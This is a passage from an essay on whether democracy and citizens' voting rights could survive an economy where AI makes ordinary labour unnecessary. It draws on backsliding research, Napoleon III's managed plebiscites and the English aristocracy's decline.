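Habit may help too, because people who have always voted expect to go on voting, and most politicians have never known another system. But habit seems to do little to protect democracy once a government has begun to break the rules. Von Knebel cites 2021 research by Boese and colleagues that found only about a fifth of democracies that began sliding towards autocracy avoided a breakdown. Economic development made a slide less likely to begin but did not help to stop one.

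Divisions within the elite offer some protection, because if one faction takes votes away, a rival leader can seek support by restoring them, as Louis Napoleon did in 1851. He wanted popular approval for his coup, but he also needed an army to carry it out. A future leader with a loyal automated army might not want popular approval enough to give anyone the vote.

Ownership would protect people only if they owned enough and could keep it. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* reports research finding that the highest-paid workers in Britain hold the most wealth and so stand to gain most if AI raises the returns on capital. People who live mainly on their wages have much less wealth to fall back on. A public fund like Norway's would spread the gains more widely, but the government would control it, so citizens would need political power to keep receiving the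 money.

Even large owners can miss out on new wealth. The computer scientist David Duvenaud gives the example of the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections when the Industrial Revolution began, but mostly missed out on the wealth it created. The aristocrats kept their political power for a long time, however, and landowners still held about half of cabinet posts between 1886 and 1914, more than a century after industrial growth began. This suggests that a group can hold office long after it loses its economic importance. Ordinary voters might also keep their rights for some time after their work lost its value, but they would not start with the aristocracy's advantages, which included wealth, titles and a chamber of Parliament that could block most laws until 1911.

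A ruler who did not need citizens might also let them keep the vote. Napoleon III let nearly all French men vote while he controlled the candidates, the newspapers and the questions in plebiscites. To do this he needed a cooperative mayor in every commune, and some of his own officials eventually held him to the rules he had made. A government that could use machines to watch voters and shape what they read would need far fewer helpers, and it could keep universal suffrage in law indefinitely.
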